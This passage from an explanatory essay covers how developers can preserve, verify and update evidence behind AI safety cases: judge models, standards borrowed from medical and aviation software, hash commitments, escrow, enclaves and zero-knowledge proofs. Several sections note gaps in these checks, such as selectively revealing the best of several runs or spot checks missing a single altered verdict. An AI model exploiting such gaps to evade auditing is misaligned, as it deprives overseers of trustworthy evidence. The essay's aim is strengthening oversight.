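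The old result is still valid as a record of what a particular judge flagged. To keep using it in a current safety case, the developer needs to test the replacement judge on the human-labelled answers. This is impossible if only the headline figure of 1.2% survives, because the new judge would have no answers to score.

### What medical devices and aircraft can teach

Other industries have long relied on software they didn't make. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls some of it "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for the device, and older software without adequate development records.

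A manufacturer must identify each SOUP item by name, maker and exact version. If a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also state what the item has to do, what hardware and software it needs, and whether any defects on the supplier's published list could create a hazard. The maintenance plan covers upgrades and what to do when the supplier stops supporting the item.

Most of this transfers directly to AI. The table above has fields for versions, known defects and events such as an upgrade or retirement. SOUP is part of the device itself, so a guard model inside a product closely resembles it, but a judge that only scores tests does not.

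Aviation's rules for software tools are a closer match for judges. DO-330, a companion to the main standard for aircraft software, explains how to qualify a tool. A tool needs qualification if engineers use it to replace or reduce required work without otherwise checking its output. The standard distinguishes tools that could put an error into aircraft software from tools that could only fail to detect one. For the most critical software, its requirements for a detection tool are stricter if engineers also use the tool's results to justify skipping other checks.

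A judge is a tool that could fail to detect an error. If a developer cancels human review because the judge found few harmful answers, the judge also replaces another check. By DO-330's logic, this developer needs stronger evidence about the judge than a developer who keeps the review.

Engineers qualify a tool for a stated use and reassess it when the tool or its operating environment changes. They might qualify a judge for one-turn English answers to a particular attack set. That qualification would not cover long agent transcripts, even with the same judge version.

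Some parts of these standards don't transfer well to classifiers. Engineers can specify what a test-coverage tool should report for a given program, but nobody can specify the right verdict for every possible answer to a dangerous request, and experts may disagree about the borderline ones. The best available substitute is an error rate measured against human labels. That rate can differ between tested models, so the developer may have to repeat the qualification for each one.

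Suppliers of judges also rarely publish a useful defect list. An evaluation library's changelog comes close, but a guard model's card usually gives average error rates, and a tester can't learn from those what kinds of harmful answer the model misses. A medical manufacturer normally decides when to install a SOUP update, while a hosted judge can change without its users doing anything.

### Checking evidence that a developer can't publish

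Some evidence has to stay private. For example, according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI tests a new model before staff can use it in their normal work, and those tests include replayed records from Codex, its coding assistant. The records probably contain the company's own code.

**Hash commitments** are the easiest way to protect such evidence from undetected changes. On the day of the test, the developer publishes a hash of the private files. An auditor who sees the files later can check that they match it. The developer should add a long random number to each file before hashing it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short file by hashing likely values, such as "safe" and "harmful", and comparing the results with the published hash.

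If the developer hashes each answer separately, an auditor can ask for 20 answers at random and check them without seeing the other 980. But the developer could still run the test five times, publish the hashes from all five runs and reveal only the best result, unless the auditor asks about every hash.

**Escrow** means that an independent custodian keeps a copy and releases it under agreed conditions. A judge's provider could deposit the weights before shutting the service down and allow auditors to use them to rescore old tests. This would protect the provider's secrets better than publishing the weights, and it would solve the retired-judge problem in the example. However, the provider has to agree before anyone needs the judge, and somebody has to pay the custodian.

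**Auditor access** lets outsiders see material that never leaves the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. The protocols include a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest, a way to resolve disputes, and terms for publication.

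To check a safety score, auditors would need permission to read the flagged answers and a random sample of the unflagged ones, and to publish how many were misclassified. The public would still have to trust the auditors, who depend on the developer to show them everything.

Trusted hardware reduces the need to trust people. Schnabl and colleagues use an enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads the encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test, so neither has to show its files to the other. The enclave runs the test and issues a signed statement that ties the hashes of the model, test code and dataset to the result. Users can later check that a service in an enclave runs the same model.

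They tried this with a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon's hardware, sending it 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks:

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | $5.80 | 1.84 |
| Same number of cores, no enclave | $2.61 | 2.04 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 |

With the enclave, the cost was about 48 times that of a graphics processor. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for the ordinary processor without the enclave. Producing 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each in the enclave would cost $29 and take about three days, compared with 60 cents and 41 minutes on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times, but they did not measure this.

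Three days and $29 are reasonable for a small model. The largest models are harder because they don't fit on one graphics processor, and protected processors could not yet work in groups when the paper appeared. Everyone also has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave.

A signed result can still be misleading. The compressed model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases in the enclave, and in 2.0% and 1.7% on two ordinary set-ups. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the differences to random word choice. If the claim had been "under 2%", chance would have decided whether the model passed, and the enclave would have certified either result. The enclave also outputs only a total, so nobody can rescore individual answers unless the auditor arranges to keep them. If the judge is a hosted service, the signed statement can cover the verdicts the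 service returned but not the model that produced them.

**Zero-knowledge proofs** remove the need to trust special hardware. The developer publishes a hash of the secret weights and then proves mathematically that a model with that hash produced a given output. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that does this for many kinds of model.

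For a language model with 250,000 parameters, generating a proof for a single token took 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes, and required a 219-gigabyte key. Checking the proof took 2.69 seconds. Generating proofs for the example's 500,000 tokens at the same rate would take 44 years of computing. Many machines could share the work, but Llama 3.1 8B has 32,000 times as many parameters as the model tested. These figures are from 2024, and newer systems are probably faster.

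South and colleagues suggest spot checks, which require less computation. Users challenge the provider to prove a few outputs after the fact. If a provider had used the wrong judge for 10% of verdicts, 30 random challenges would catch at least one of them 96% of the time. But they would almost certainly miss a single altered verdict, which is enough to move the example past its limit.

For now, the most practical combination is probably to publish hashes of everything on the day of the test and let an auditor rescore the answers on site. Trusted hardware is worth adding for small judges and guard models, which fit into it more easily than frontier models do.

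### Keeping the case up to date

Goemans and colleagues' template includes a revision protocol, a document that explains how the developer will update the case when circumstances change. They mainly have new kinds of cyberattack in mind, but the same document could cover changes to the evidence:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| The judge's provider announces an update, or verdicts on the anchor set change | Rescore the stored answers and recompute the bound |
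| Somebody finds duplicate or mislabelled prompts | Recompute without them |
| A library fix affects how the software reads answers | Apply the new code to the stored answers |
| The provider announces the judge's retirement | Score the stored answers with both the old judge and its replacement before the shutdown |
| The developer changes the model, system prompt or safeguards | Rerun the test |
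| A new kind of attack appears | Add prompts and rerun |

Only the last two events require new answers from the model. After any of the first four, somebody who kept the old answers can usually update the safety case within a day.

The developer also has to act in time. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer can notice a rising risk and change its deployment within one month, before the risk passes the acceptable limit. The paper calls the month an arbitrary placeholder, but any response period must include the time needed to notice the problem. A developer that checks its judge every three months can't rely on a one-month reaction time for problems that only the judge would reveal.

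Some researchers want "dynamic" safety cases that update themselves as evidence arrives. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) explains why these cases are hard to build at scale. They need continuous checking and version tracking of evidence, and a live product can produce more data than anyone can process. Revising the argument automatically is also difficult, and there are no common standards or mature tools for it.

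Recomputing a bound and marking the claim that depends on it as unsupported are easy to automate, but deciding what the failure means for the whole case is harder. The thirteenth flag might be a mistake, or another safeguard might make the extra harmful answers less important. A sensible system would report the failure automatically and leave revising the case to the person responsible for it.

### Which fields to keep if a full record costs too much

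A developer may object that it runs hundreds of tests and can't keep thirteen fields for each. For most fields, the cost is small. The example's 1,000 answers come to about 2 megabytes of text, and a program can record versions, dates and hashes while the test runs. The developer can rank the rest by whether anyone could recover them later:

| Priority | Fields | Cost in the example | If missing |
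|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw outputs, with every verdict and score | 2 megabytes, in secure storage | Nobody can recompute or rescore |
| 2 | Archived prompts, judge prompt and threshold, analysis script | Under 1 megabyte | Nobody can be sure what the test measured |
| 3 | Model and judge versions, settings, dates, sources, hashes, library versions | Automatic | Reruns are guesswork |
| 4 | Responsible person and review events | A few minutes | Nobody acts when something changes |
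| 5 | Human validation sample | About 17 hours to label everything once | The judge's error rates are unknown, but people can label the answers later |
| 6 | Archived judge weights | About 16 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model | Nobody can rescore with the same judge if its owner withdraws it |
| 7 | Licences and known defects | An hour or two | A later checker can often look them up |

Human labels rank fifth only because they can be added later. A developer needs them before claiming that under 2% of answers are harmful. A developer who can't afford them yet should keep the answers and claim only that under 2% were flagged.

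Raw outputs are harder to keep than this table suggests, because some contain dangerous instructions or private data. The developer has to restrict access to them and may have to delete a few. It can still keep the verdicts and hashes of the deleted outputs, so that a checker can recompute the rate and see which outputs are missing.

Reviews will probably cost more than storage. If every changed file triggers an investigation, staff will start to ignore the alerts. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and Krook (2025) propose a way to decide which defeaters to investigate first, though they found it difficult to quantify how much confidence a safety case deserves.

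In the example, the margin below the limit is a good guide to how urgently to review changes to the judge. One extra flag would make a claim of "under 2%" false, so every change to the judge deserves a review. A claim of "under 10%" would still hold with 80 flags, so the developer could reasonably review a minor judge update last.
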